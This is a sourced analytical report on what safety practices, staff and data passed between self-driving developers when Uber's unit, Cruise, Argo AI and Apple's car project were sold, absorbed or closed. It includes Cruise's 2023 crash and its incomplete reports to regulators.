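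A safety case's framework is also easier to produce than its evidence. In July 2019, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers argued, under the heading *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, that such announcements mean little unless the developer states the environment it assumes. Aurora did state one in its next safety report, the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022), when its vehicles were driving in Pennsylvania, California and Texas, by day and night, on roads with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph. Evidence from the Uber unit's 25 mph loop could not have shown that a truck was safe at 75 mph, so Aurora could reuse the framework but had to produce most of the evidence about its trucks itself.

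### Transfer or a common trend

The similarities might have arisen without any transfer, because developers were adopting similar methods at the time. Nuclear power, aviation and rail had used safety cases long before. In October 2020, two months before the Uber deal, Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) described how the company judged its own driverless service. Waymo later also published a safety case approach, which takes the "absence of unreasonable risk" as its top-level goal and breaks it down by layers (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle, 2023).

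Waymo had no connection to the sale and also developed a safety case, so Aurora's use of one is not evidence that it learned anything from Uber. But Waymo organised its argument differently. A common trend can explain why Uber and Aurora both wanted a structured argument, but not why Aurora's had the same five principles as Uber's.

Aurora could also have copied the framework without buying the unit. Uber had published it online and promised to let others review and use it. The unit had also joined an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which reported that Beuse hoped to "build upon the Safety Case Framework with our peers" there.

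The purchase brought Aurora people who knew why the framework was written as it was. A competitor could read its claim about operators but would have to guess which problems had led Uber's unit to include it, while Beuse and any safety engineers who moved could explain. Beuse and former colleagues most likely brought the outline with them from Uber's unit. Hiring Beuse alone might have had much the same effect on the outline, so the framework is better evidence for the value of keeping safety leaders than of buying a whole company.

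### Reporting rules and unfinished work

The right to stop testing is harder to trace than the five principles or the six advisers because it is much less distinctive. The unit's rule came before Aurora's nearly identical one of 2022, and Aurora's safety report of that year has a section called "Safety Concern Reporting", which is close to the unit's name for its system. But the unit had hired someone from aviation to run operational safety, so both companies may have taken the rule from that industry.

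Such a rule is weak evidence of safety. Uber's unit had invited operators to report each other before the Tempe crash, and this did not prevent it. Neither company has published how many concerns the unit's staff raised before and after the sale.

Aurora continued to work on a safety management system. By August 2021 it had published advice on how to set one up, and its 2022 report covered the subject under the principle "trustworthy". But the NTSB had addressed its recommendation to Uber's unit by name, and it can recommend changes but not order them. Aurora could have completed the unit's plan, merged it with its own or started again. Whichever it did, the important question for safety is whether the new system had the functions that the unit lacked in 2018, such as routine checks on operators.

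### Data and tools

Urmson's post gives the best public description of the technical assets Aurora wanted. The unit had built tools that let engineers search its driving logs for particular situations, and others that showed how a software change would affect the car's behaviour. It had a faster process for labelling objects in sensor recordings so that software could learn to recognise them. It had also rewritten its software platform and reworked how it made maps. Aurora was also interested in the unit's hardware, including a liquid-cooled computer, which was further off in Aurora's own plans.

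All of this could help safety. With a good search tool, an engineer could find every recording of someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night and test new software on them. But Urmson wrote on the day of the announcement, before Aurora owned the unit, so he could only say that Aurora looked forward to building on the work. His post is not evidence that Aurora's engineers later replayed the unit's logs or used them to find a fault.

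Uber's tools probably stayed useful longer than its recordings, because Aurora's vehicles use the company's own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to the 2022 safety report, Aurora's lidar detects objects at 450 metres, compared with about 200 for traditional lidar, and measures their speed directly. Engineers could still use details from an old recording, such as a pedestrian's path and the car's speed, to rebuild the situation in a simulator. Aurora relies heavily on simulation, and reported that its software had completed more than two million simulated left turns across oncoming traffic before attempting one on a road.

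The differences between cars and trucks further limit the value of the old data. Uber's unit had learned about pedestrians close to the car and passengers waiting to be picked up. A truck on a Texas highway encounters these situations less often, though a pedestrian on a highway at night is at least as hard to avoid. The unit's most painful lesson, that software must allow for people in places where they are not supposed to be, applies to both cars and trucks.

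### Aurora's driverless trucks

In its 2022 report, Aurora promised not to launch its autonomous trucks until it had completed the safety case for driverless operation. Its only complete safety case at the time required operators in the cab. That promise was stricter than Uber's practice in 2017, when its self-driving unit removed the second operator from each car without adequately replacing that person's contribution to safety.

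Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after declaring its safety case complete. Within weeks Paccar, which built the trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that its system did not need one. In July it announced driverless operation at night, and in October it announced a service from Fort Worth to El Paso.

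The disagreement with Paccar shows a limit of the method Aurora had adopted. The company that writes a safety case also decides when it is complete. Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) pointed out that, unless Congress acted, companies, not the government, would judge when self-driving cars were safe enough for public roads. In this case Paccar, a supplier, provided the outside check. Paccar had its own reputation and liability to consider, so its request does not prove that the trucks were unsafe without a person aboard.

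If the person in the seat could intervene in an emergency, a crash-free trip is weaker evidence that Aurora's trucks can drive safely on their own than a crash-free trip with an empty cab. The early years of driverless trucking also cover far too few miles to show whether what Aurora took from Uber made its trucks safer. Aurora argued in 2021 against judging safety by miles driven.

Crash rates at Uber's unit and Aurora are also hard to compare, because Uber's unit tested cars in cities and Aurora's main product is a truck that drives on highways. Aurora's rate could be lower because its roads are simpler, or higher because its vehicles are heavier and travel faster. It would be fairer to compare Aurora with another truck developer that had similar routes and had not bought Uber's unit, though the two would still differ in money, staff and technology.

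### What Uber kept

Uber still offers self-driving rides and deliveries, using vehicles that other companies develop. It issued safety guidelines for these partners in 2022 and revised them in December 2025. Uber (2025) divides a partner's safety into the organisation, the vehicle and the operations. The part on the organisation covers safety policies and objectives, risk management, assurance and promotion. These are almost exactly the four parts that the NTSB had told Uber's own self-driving unit to include in its safety management system. Uber may have taken them from aviation, where they are also standard, but either way it now expects its partners to have the elements that its own unit lacked in 2018.

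A partner must first submit a safety plan that covers the proposed service, the partner's approach to safety, its compliance with rules and standards, its response to incidents and the figures it will report. Uber then holds meetings and attends a demonstration before deciding whether to recommend the partner. Once the service is running, the partner reports collisions, traffic citations, complaints and other measures every month. Uber encourages partners to use a safety case, and says a complete one would usually satisfy this part of the plan.

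Uber can refuse to list a partner that does not meet its requirements, so it has some power over safety even though it does not build the vehicles. It also receives reports from several developers and can compare them, as a regulator could.

But Uber gave up most of its ability to check a partner's safety work. The guidelines say that Uber judges a partner's submission "without verifying assumptions and artifacts" behind its approach to safety, that Uber lacks the operational details that inform the partner's decisions, and that the partner alone is responsible for deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough. A reviewer at Uber can question the partner and advise against working with it, whereas an engineer in the old unit could have opened the logs, changed the software or asked for a halt to testing.

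Uber may also have lost some of its links with the rest of the industry when it sold the unit. The unit was a member of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium before the sale, and Uber says its own active role there began in early 2023, two years after the sale closed. Since then, Uber has helped lead a working group on which safety information developers should share.

This kind of review might have missed the weakness that the NTSB found after the Tempe crash. In early 2018, Uber's unit could have shown a visitor a ban on phones, a three-week training course, cameras facing every operator and a disciplinary policy. All of these were real, and a demonstration with an attentive operator would probably have gone well. The NTSB found the weakness by asking how often anyone watched the videos, and the unit had no record of this.

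## Cruise's absorption into General Motors

Cruise, like Uber's unit, had written safety procedures that its staff did not follow when they were needed. One employee told investigators that on the night of the worst crash in Cruise's history, colleagues abandoned the company's playbook for serious incidents because they found it too laborious. Cruise lost its permit and most of its leaders because of what it told regulators over the following days.

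### The San Francisco crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal in downtown San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. Cruise (2024) later filed reports from two investigations with California's utilities commission, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the crash and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with officials.

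The Cruise car hit the woman 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Cruise car had tracked her accurately while she was on foot, but began to lose track of her within a second of the first collision. It started braking a quarter of a second before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either.

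The software then made its worst mistake, recording a frontal impact as a side impact. Just before impact, the car's lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the tracking data placed her beside the car. The software chose how to stop based on which side of the car had hit something. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. Because it had recorded a side impact, the software instead tried to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

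After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car set off again with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified them. The software stopped the car because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a fault. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

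The woman survived with severe injuries. Cruise paid her between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews (2024), in *In a single night*.

### What Cruise told regulators

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues on the company's chat system about the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise began briefing officials that morning. The staff giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and then answer questions. In three of the four meetings that day, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging in any of them. Only the city's police, fire and transport officials, who could see the video properly, asked about it.

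Cruise sent the video to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, the same day, but its written report and the follow-up report on 11 October both left out the dragging. A paralegal was mainly responsible for these reports, with little supervision from the company's lawyers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not receive the full video until ten days after its briefing, and learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation.

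Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's leaders had focused on proving to the press that the Nissan caused the crash, and nobody was responsible for ensuring that every agency received the same facts. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team within a day. According to Mathews, when safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, the two men replied that the data did not justify it.

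The law firm did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. But its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors' own.

Cruise later accepted a harsher account than the law firm's. In November 2024 it admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The law firm's finding relied heavily on the staff's attempts to play the video, while the charge concerned the written report. This only partly explains why the two accounts differ.

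### Was competition with Waymo to blame?

The evidence that rivalry made Cruise careless comes mostly from unnamed insiders. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) cited people present at management meetings who said Vogt was determined to establish the service nationwide before Waymo did. General Motors executives, including general counsel Craig Glidden, asked whether Cruise's processes were robust enough, and some Cruise staff discussed running fewer cars in parts of San Francisco. The insiders said Vogt dismissed these concerns.

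Former employees gave Mathews a similar account of 2023. One said that Vogt was improvising deployment decisions at night, and that Cruise had set a target of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of the year. Another described constantly feeling that General Motors was watching and expected results, and that Waymo was better. But a third said that Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before it began charging for rides in 2022, and that at that time it would shrink or stop the fleet over even small problems. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the later expansion.

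Quinn Emanuel's findings do not mention Waymo, but this is weak evidence that competition was harmless. The firm's assignment excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations, where pressure to expand would have done the most damage. A larger fleet encounters more unusual situations, and faster expansion leaves less time to find faults such as the one that caused a frontal impact to be classified as a side impact.

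Competition is less convincing as an explanation for what Cruise told regulators. The messages from that night that Quinn Emanuel quotes are about hostile news coverage. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco, so worries about Waymo may have made the coverage seem more threatening, but nobody has said so on the record.

Waymo faced the same competition and drove 20 million miles with human drivers before it removed them, according to Mathews. Competition did not force every company to hurry, although it is easier for a company to be careful when it is ahead. Vogt's appetite for risk and the revenue target probably mattered at least as much as competition.

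### Repairs under closer control

Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise dismissed nine other leaders in December. General Motors, which had owned most of Cruise since 2016, then began using its existing powers over the company. Glidden became co-president, and a General Motors board member became vice chairman. Before the crash, General Motors had left regulatory affairs, legal matters and communications to Cruise's executives, although its head of product safety, Regina Carto, regularly met several of them.

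In February 2024, Cruise appointed Steve Kenner as chief safety officer. He oversaw its safety management systems and worked directly with its board. General Motors' president interviewed him for the job. Kenner told Mathews that he could veto any step in the return to the road, including the use of cars with human drivers. Cruise planned to remap each city, then offer rides with a human supervisor, and finally return to driverless operation. By May it was preparing to test in Phoenix with people at the wheel.

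Money may explain some of this caution, because General Motors also cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. Cruise stopped giving employees shares and paid them only in cash. That reduced their stake in rapid growth but gave experienced people less reason to stay.

### How many people were left

General Motors ended the funding in December 2024. On 4 February 2025 it announced that Cruise was now a wholly owned subsidiary and that about half the remaining staff would lose their jobs. NBC New York reported that chief executive Marc Whitten, Kenner, and the heads of human resources and government affairs were leaving that week. Mo Elshenawy, the chief technology officer, was to stay until the end of April to help with the handover.

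Published staff numbers seem to conflict, mainly because they refer to different dates. The table puts them in order.

| Date | Employees | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Before the December 2023 cuts | 3,800 | Claims Journal's figure; Mathews rounds it to almost 4,000 |
| After those cuts | 2,900 | 24% fewer |
| End of 2024 | 2,300 | A General Motors spokesman said "nearly 2,300" |
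| After the February 2025 cuts | 1,150 | About half of 2,300 |
| Engineers and related staff among them | 1,000 | About 88% of 1,150 |

The two cuts are easy to confuse because both were reported as involving roughly 1,000 people. The first removed about 900, and the second affected more than 1,000, according to Wessling (2025), in *Cruise cuts nearly half of staff as GM focuses on consumer AVs*. Between the two, Cruise lost another 600 or so employees, presumably through resignations and smaller cuts. The people dismissed in February had 60 days' notice, so a payroll count in March would have included many who were no longer doing important work. None of these figures includes contractors, who did some of the driving and attended crash scenes.

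At least 70% of the people Cruise employed before the December 2023 cuts had left or received notice by February 2025. If only two of them had understood a particular test, and departures were random, the chance of losing both would have been about 49%. The same calculation gave 11.5% for a start-up's staff in the first year after an acquisition. At Cruise, the risk was probably lower for engineers, whom General Motors tried to keep, and higher for people in other jobs.

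Some of those other jobs were important for safety, because incident analysts, remote operators and regulatory staff know how a car behaves in service and what officials need to hear about it. The December 2023 cuts had already made the crash harder to investigate. Two remote operators had told a colleague what they saw or heard that night, but Cruise had laid them off by the time Quinn Emanuel learned of them. One declined an interview and the other did not reply, so the investigators had only the colleague's notes.

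### Kenner's eight employers

Kenner's career is a good test of whether people carry safety knowledge from one company to another. Before Cruise, he had worked for Uber's self-driving unit and on Apple's car project, two of the other three big programmes that closed or changed hands. He had also run automotive safety at Ford, which later backed the third, Argo AI. The table starts with Ford and leaves out his earlier engineering jobs at General Motors and Chrysler.

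| Employer | Kenner's post | Known dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Global director of automotive safety | Before Apple |
| Apple | Director of product integrity, Special Projects Group | Before Uber |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Director of product safety engineering | In post in 2019 |
| Aurora | Director of safety standards | Left by June 2021 |
| Locomation (trucks) | Vice president of safety, later chief product and safety officer | From June 2021 |
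| Kodiak (trucks) | Vice president of safety | From May 2023 |
| Cruise | Chief safety officer | February 2024 to February 2025 |
| Torc (trucks) | Chief safety officer | From April 2025 |

His responsibilities at these companies overlapped a good deal. Air Freight News' *Locomation hires industry safety veteran Kenner as Vice President of Safety* (2021) reports that he covered software safety and fault handling at Uber's unit and led a team working on safety standards and metrics at Aurora. According to Kodiak (2023), he was responsible for safety throughout that company, including its fleet operations and safety management systems. Cruise credited him with defining Kodiak's safety case for driverless trucks. He could therefore tell Cruise how several other developers had approached the same problems.

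The companies' announcements praise Kenner as a new executive and describe his duties, but they don't report what changed because of him. Showing that a method moved with him would require something as distinctive as the five principles he presented for Uber's unit in 2019, which Aurora later adopted. Even in that case, someone else may have brought the principles to Aurora, because Kenner left before it published its framework. If he joined Aurora when it bought the unit, he stayed for five months at most.

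Such short stays limit what one person can build. Uber's unit had estimated that a full safety management system would take it four to five years, but Kenner had one year at Cruise and about nine months at Kodiak. He also could not take his veto with him, because Cruise had given it to its chief safety officer. The February 2025 announcements named nobody to take over that role.

Two months after leaving Cruise, Kenner joined Torc, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. He reports to the chief executive and leads a team of safety experts, according to Torc (2025). His knowledge of what went wrong at Cruise stayed in the industry, but it benefited a truck developer rather than General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

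### What reached General Motors

General Motors gained about 1,000 engineers and related staff, along with full ownership of Cruise's technology. On the day of the cuts in February 2025, its head of software engineering, Dave Richardson, told Wessling that the company intended to speed up work on both assisted and autonomous driving by combining Cruise's technology and talent with the Super Cruise team.

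By August 2025 General Motors was trying to rehire some of the Cruise staff who had left, Bloomberg reported. That suggests it had cut too many staff for its plans, or that its plans had grown. It had also appointed Sterling Anderson, a co-founder of Aurora, as chief product officer, so its knowledge of driverless cars now comes from at least two of the original developers, Cruise and Aurora.

In October 2025, General Motors announced it would sell cars with eyes-off driving from 2028, beginning with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. The company said it was using Cruise's AI models, trained on five million driverless miles, and Cruise's simulation tools. This statement is stronger evidence of transfer than Richardson's remark because the company named particular assets, but it does not show that anyone used them to find a fault in General Motors' own software.

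Five million miles of city driving is plenty of data for training software, but it is too little to measure serious risk precisely. The October 2023 crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian. With only one such injury in five million miles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The data also came from cars with Cruise's sensors, mostly on city streets, while eyes-off driving will start on highways.

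The simulation tools should be more widely useful. A former employee told Mathews that Cruise had run billions of simulated miles in a system that staff called "the matrix". Engineers could use such a system to recreate the San Francisco crash with a different car and test whether that car's software recognised a person underneath. Cruise staff also recorded road incidents, such as cars freezing in the middle of a junction, in a database with photographs and notes. An engineer who had never worked on the robotaxis could read those entries but might not know which ones had worried the people who wrote them.

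A driver using Super Cruise would normally feel an impact and stop. In the eyes-off car that General Motors plans for 2028, the person may be reading, so the software has to respond correctly in the first seconds after a collision. That was Cruise's hardest lesson, and the plan makes it more relevant than it seemed when General Motors was turning from robotaxis to Super Cruise.

Cruise's new practices for dealing with regulators are harder to trace. Quinn Emanuel had recommended a small regulatory team reporting directly to the chief executive, but Kenner and the head of government affairs, who were obvious people to pass on that arrangement, left in February 2025. General Motors probably retained some of their experience through Carto. As of May 2024, she had attended every meeting Kenner held with NHTSA, and the two spoke almost daily. She was already a General Motors executive, so keeping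 that knowledge did not depend on retaining Cruise staff.

### Cruise's legal duties after the takeover

Cruise had accepted two sets of federal obligations in the months before General Motors stopped its funding. The first came from NHTSA's *Consent Order* of 26 September 2024. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete crash reports and had to submit a plan for improving them. Every 90 days it also had to report on

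- where, how far and in what mode its cars had driven;
- important changes to the self-driving software;
- traffic violations by cars that were driving themselves;
- the safety measures and thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or cut back.

NHTSA wrote the order so that it would still apply if Cruise changed owners. It binds Cruise's parents, successors and assigns, and Cruise gave up any defence based on changes to its corporate structure. Cruise also stated that General Motors would attend the quarterly meetings and make its best efforts to support compliance. The order ran for two years, until September 2026, unless NHTSA used its power to extend it by up to a year.

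The order probably had little practical effect after the robotaxi programme ended. Most of the reports it requires concern cars running Cruise's software, so a company with few such cars has little to report. The general duty to report crashes is more durable because NHTSA's underlying rule also covers Level 2 driver assistance, and so applies to crashes involving Super Cruise whether or not Cruise exists.

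The second set of obligations came from the criminal case. Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back the charge as long as the company keeps its promises. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and agreed to run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The agreement lasts three years, until November 2027.

Cruise remained bound by both settlements after becoming a wholly owned subsidiary, because it was still the same legal entity. If General Motors later dissolved Cruise, the consent order's successor clause would keep the order in force until it expired. Deferred prosecution agreements usually bind successors too. But a compliance programme needs people to run it, and the chief safety officer left three months into the three-year term.

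State permits work differently because they impose duties on a company only while it operates. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit more than a year before the funding ended. Cruise applied in April 2024 to have it restored, and the state was still considering the application in May. Cruise also paid the state's utilities commission $112,500 over its account of the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. General Motors does not need a driverless permit to sell Super Cruise, so the conditions of Cruise's permit did not carry over to that product.

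Investors have had less success than regulators in holding the parent company responsible. They sued, alleging that Cruise's cars had been described as more advanced than they were. In February 2026, a federal judge found that the investors had adequately alleged some misstatements but dismissed the claims against General Motors and its executives because people at Cruise had made those statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). A parent company can therefore inherit a subsidiary's reporting duties by contract without being liable for what the subsidiary's leaders said about safety.

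## Argo AI's closure and Apple's cancelled car

After Argo AI closed, Ford and Volkswagen each hired part of its staff. When Apple cancelled its car, it moved many of the project's employees to AI work. No company took over either project the way General Motors took over Cruise. Neither exit followed a public investigation like those that exposed weaknesses at Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise, so outsiders know less about the safety practices that could have been lost.

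### Argo's safety practice in 2022

Argo said it was the first self-driving developer to have outsiders validate how it selected, trained and supervised its test drivers. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited these practices in 2021. EV Pulse reported that the audit found Argo met industry standards and sometimes exceeded them, and that Argo's training course lasted four weeks. Uber's unit had a three-week course at the time of the Tempe crash, but it failed mainly at supervision, so the audit of Argo's supervision matters more than the extra week of training.

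In May 2022, Argo began driverless operation in Miami and Austin. Argo AI (2022) said TÜV SÜD had reviewed its hazard analysis, safety concept and operating requirements, then visited its test track for final validation. Argo itself had approached the auditor, and it announced the result without the test data.

The driverless tests were limited to daytime business hours and at first carried only employees, according to Claims Journal's *Argo Testing Driverless Vehicles on Miami and Austin Streets* (2022). Argo's public rides with Lyft in Miami Beach had begun with safety drivers. On 95% of those trips, Argo said, its cars encountered pedestrians outside designated walking areas, a situation that Uber's software had not allowed for in 2018. The figure measures how often Argo's cars faced this hazard, not how well they handled it.

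Argo reported 12 crashes to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2022, according to *Argo AI Moves to Reassure Public on Driverless Tech* (Hope, 2022). Comparing Argo with its rivals would also require the number of miles driven and the severity of each crash.

Some of Argo's methods were public before it closed, including technical guidelines for driving near cyclists that any company can still follow. Argo worked on them with the League of American Bicyclists and encouraged other developers to follow them, Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

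In August 2022, Argo AI set up an outside safety council and named members including former heads of two federal road-safety agencies and Robert Sumwalt, who had chaired the NTSB when it criticised Uber's unit. Sumwalt, who had just agreed to advise Argo, wrote of the company that "no question is off limits," in a post quoted by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. Argo closed less than three months later. Aurora had kept all six of the Uber unit's advisers, but part of the Argo council's job was to advise on launching commercial driverless services, which Ford was giving up.

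Streetsblog USA's *Why the Argo Shut Down Is a Bad Sign* (2022) reported fears that the remaining companies, particularly Tesla, would be less responsible than Argo. It quoted Edward Niedermeyer, a podcast host and author of a critical book about Tesla, who thought Argo "did things the right way" and suffered for it. If he was right about Argo, its exit resembles the case in Polborn's model where a cautious firm leaves and the risk rises slightly. But this is one commentator's opinion, and Argo's published record is too limited to rank it against its rivals.

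### Where Argo's staff went

Argo was shrinking before it closed. In July 2022 it shut its Washington operation and laid off 150 people, according to Wessling (2022) in *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown*. It announced its closure on 26 October, when it had about 2,000 employees.

| Group | Number | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hired by Ford | About 550 | Staff of Latitude AI, announced in March 2023 |
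| Moving to Volkswagen | Nearly 100 | Transfers still under way in July 2023 |
| Working at Stack AV, the founders' next company | Up to 150 | Its whole workforce in September 2023, not necessarily all from Argo |
| Named in American layoff notices | About 1,330 | Six areas; may overlap with the other rows |

The first three groups total at most 800 people, or 40% of Argo's staff. The other 1,200 or more may have joined other self-driving companies or left the field.

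The layoff figure is the total from notices that Argo sent to state governments. WARN Firehose's *Argo AI Layoffs* lists 679 people in the Pittsburgh area, 173 in Michigan, 79 in Miami and 64 in New Jersey. Layoff Tracker gives 257 for California, and Reuters' *Ford's shuttered unit Argo lays off 78 employees in Austin* (2022) gives the remaining 78. People named in the notices did not necessarily end up without a job. Argo wrote in its Michigan notice that some employees "may be offered employment with a new company", according to *Argo AI to lay off 173 in Michigan* (2022). Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, spoke that week of hiring "a couple hundred" people, and Ford eventually hired more than twice as many.

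The layoffs left little time for a handover. The cuts in Austin, one of the two cities where Argo ran driverless cars, took effect on 1 November, six days after the announcement. *Argo AI is shutting down* (Wessling, 2022) reports that Argo promised departing staff severance pay, insurance and two bonuses, one of them due when the deal with Ford and Volkswagen closed. That bonus could have encouraged people to cooperate until then, but someone who has already stopped work can't easily show a successor how to run a test.

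Ford's new subsidiary had the best chance of keeping Argo's engineering knowledge. Its recruits included safety engineers and test operations staff, according to The Robot Report, but they no longer worked on robotaxis.

Volkswagen hired fewer people but gave them work much closer to their old jobs. Its manager in Austin said they brought "all the operations competencies", along with Argo's fleet control app and booking platform, according to Creative Collaboration's *In Austin, Volkswagen to test autonomous ID Buzz vehicles* (2023). Volkswagen was preparing a driverless service in a city where Argo had already tested one. But its vans use a driving system from Mobileye, under an agreement Mobileye (2024) announced. Argo's procedures for running a fleet could therefore survive at Volkswagen, but most of the evidence that Argo's software was safe no longer had a use.

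Argo's founders, Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander, started Stack AV with their colleague Brett Browning to develop self-driving trucks. The three had set Argo's priorities, and neither Ford nor Volkswagen owned their new company. The Japanese investor SoftBank reportedly provided more than $1 billion (Naughton and Welch, 2023, *SoftBank places big bet autonomous trucks will 'fundamentally change' supply chains*). Bloomberg News' *Former Ford, VW Executives Start Stack AV* (2023) reported that the company already had test trucks on the road by September 2023.

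Another senior figure, Summer Craze Fowler, was an information and security executive at Argo from 2018 to 2022, then went to Motional and later to Torc Robotics, the truck developer that also hired Steve Kenner after he left Cruise. Fowler's speciality is protecting computer systems from attack. That matters in a car controlled by software, but it is a different job from deciding whether the car drives safely. It is unclear where the people who made those decisions at Argo went.

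### Ford's BlueCruise and two fatal crashes

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, but Argo's former staff did not build the system in those cars. Ford hired Argo's engineers in 2023, and both cars were 2022 models running version 1.0, installed at the factory. BlueCruise launched in 2021, when Argo was still developing robotaxis. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that even today's BlueCruise comes largely from suppliers. Latitude has developed the second generation, which Ford plans to launch in 2027.

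The crashes are still useful evidence of the kinds of safety knowledge Ford needed when it hired Argo's staff. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes both. On 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E on a highway in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E drove through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia at 72 mph. It hit a stopped car and pushed it into another, and the drivers of those two cars died. Neither the Ford drivers nor the cars' systems braked or steered before impact.

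The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. It also blamed overreliance on the automation in both cases and found several weaknesses in Ford's design.

The first concerned stationary vehicles. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a vehicle its sensors had never detected moving. Ford worried that the system would mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems of that type to reach the certainty needed to brake in such conditions.

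Uber's engineers had also chosen to delay hard braking because of false alarms. Both designs relied on the human to deal with whatever the software ignored, and in all three crashes the human was not paying attention.

The second weakness was in the driver-monitoring camera system. It gave a warning only after the driver had looked away from the road for more than five consecutive seconds, and a brief glance ahead reset the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second could spend 54 seconds of every minute looking elsewhere without a warning. The camera also could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it.

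Ford also let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit and use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. The NTSB asked Ford to change both, and to make the monitoring system count short distractions that add up over time. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, thought the crashes could still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, according to Shepardson. Regulators also escalated a separate investigation, according to a headline in Carscoops' *Drivers Trusted Ford's BlueCruise So Much That Neither Touched The Brakes*.

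### Did Argo's methods reach Ford's driver assistance?

Argo knew a lot about how to keep a person attentive while a car drives itself, which is one of BlueCruise's main problems. But Argo could choose its test drivers, train them for four weeks and take them off the job if they looked at their phones. Ford sells cars to the public and has to keep drivers attentive with a camera and a warning, so Argo's written procedures for drivers would need a lot of adaptation.

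Argo's knowledge of driverless operation may become more useful as Ford asks less of the driver. The second-generation BlueCruise will handle merges and interchanges, though the driver must still watch the road. The eyes-off system Ford plans for 2028 will need to deal with a stopped car by itself until the driver takes over.

Ford has also changed who controls the data. Latitude's chief executive, Sammy Omari, told Levin that most carmakers' driver assistance combines modules from several suppliers, and the carmaker sees little of what they record. The NTSB found that Ford could be slow to learn of crashes involving its own system. With hardware and software developed at Latitude, Ford's engineers should be able to replay a near miss and test a fix, as robotaxi developers normally do. This is the most plausible way Argo's practices could make Ford's cars safer.

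Argo's old recordings are probably less important. Latitude's chief technology officer, Peter Carr, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *'The price is really the point'*, that the company rethought the sensors from scratch. The first vehicle to use them will be a $28,350 pickup truck, with much cheaper equipment than a robotaxi. Omari expects the system to improve mainly by learning from the trucks customers drive.

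The launch will partly test whether Argo's safety practices carried over to Latitude. If the new system counts repeated short glances and responds to stopped cars at highway speed, Ford will have fixed two of the worst faults in the old one. But the NTSB's public criticism could explain those fixes as well as anything the engineers learned at Argo. A Latitude test procedure with a revision history going back to Argo would be much better evidence, but Ford would have to publish it or show it to an investigator.

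### What Apple made public

Apple's main public account of its safety practice is a seven-page document, Apple's *Our Approach to Automated Driving System Safety* (2019). Apple issued it in February 2019, 11 months after the Tempe crash. It does not mention Uber, but several of its rules cover the same weaknesses:

- Each test car had a safety driver, who kept both hands on the wheel, and an operator, who monitored the software and helped keep the driver alert.
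- They could use phones only when the car was parked.
- Applicants had to pass a drug test and have no serious accidents or drink-driving convictions in the previous ten years.
- After any incident, testing stopped until staff had reviewed the car's data and finished an internal investigation.

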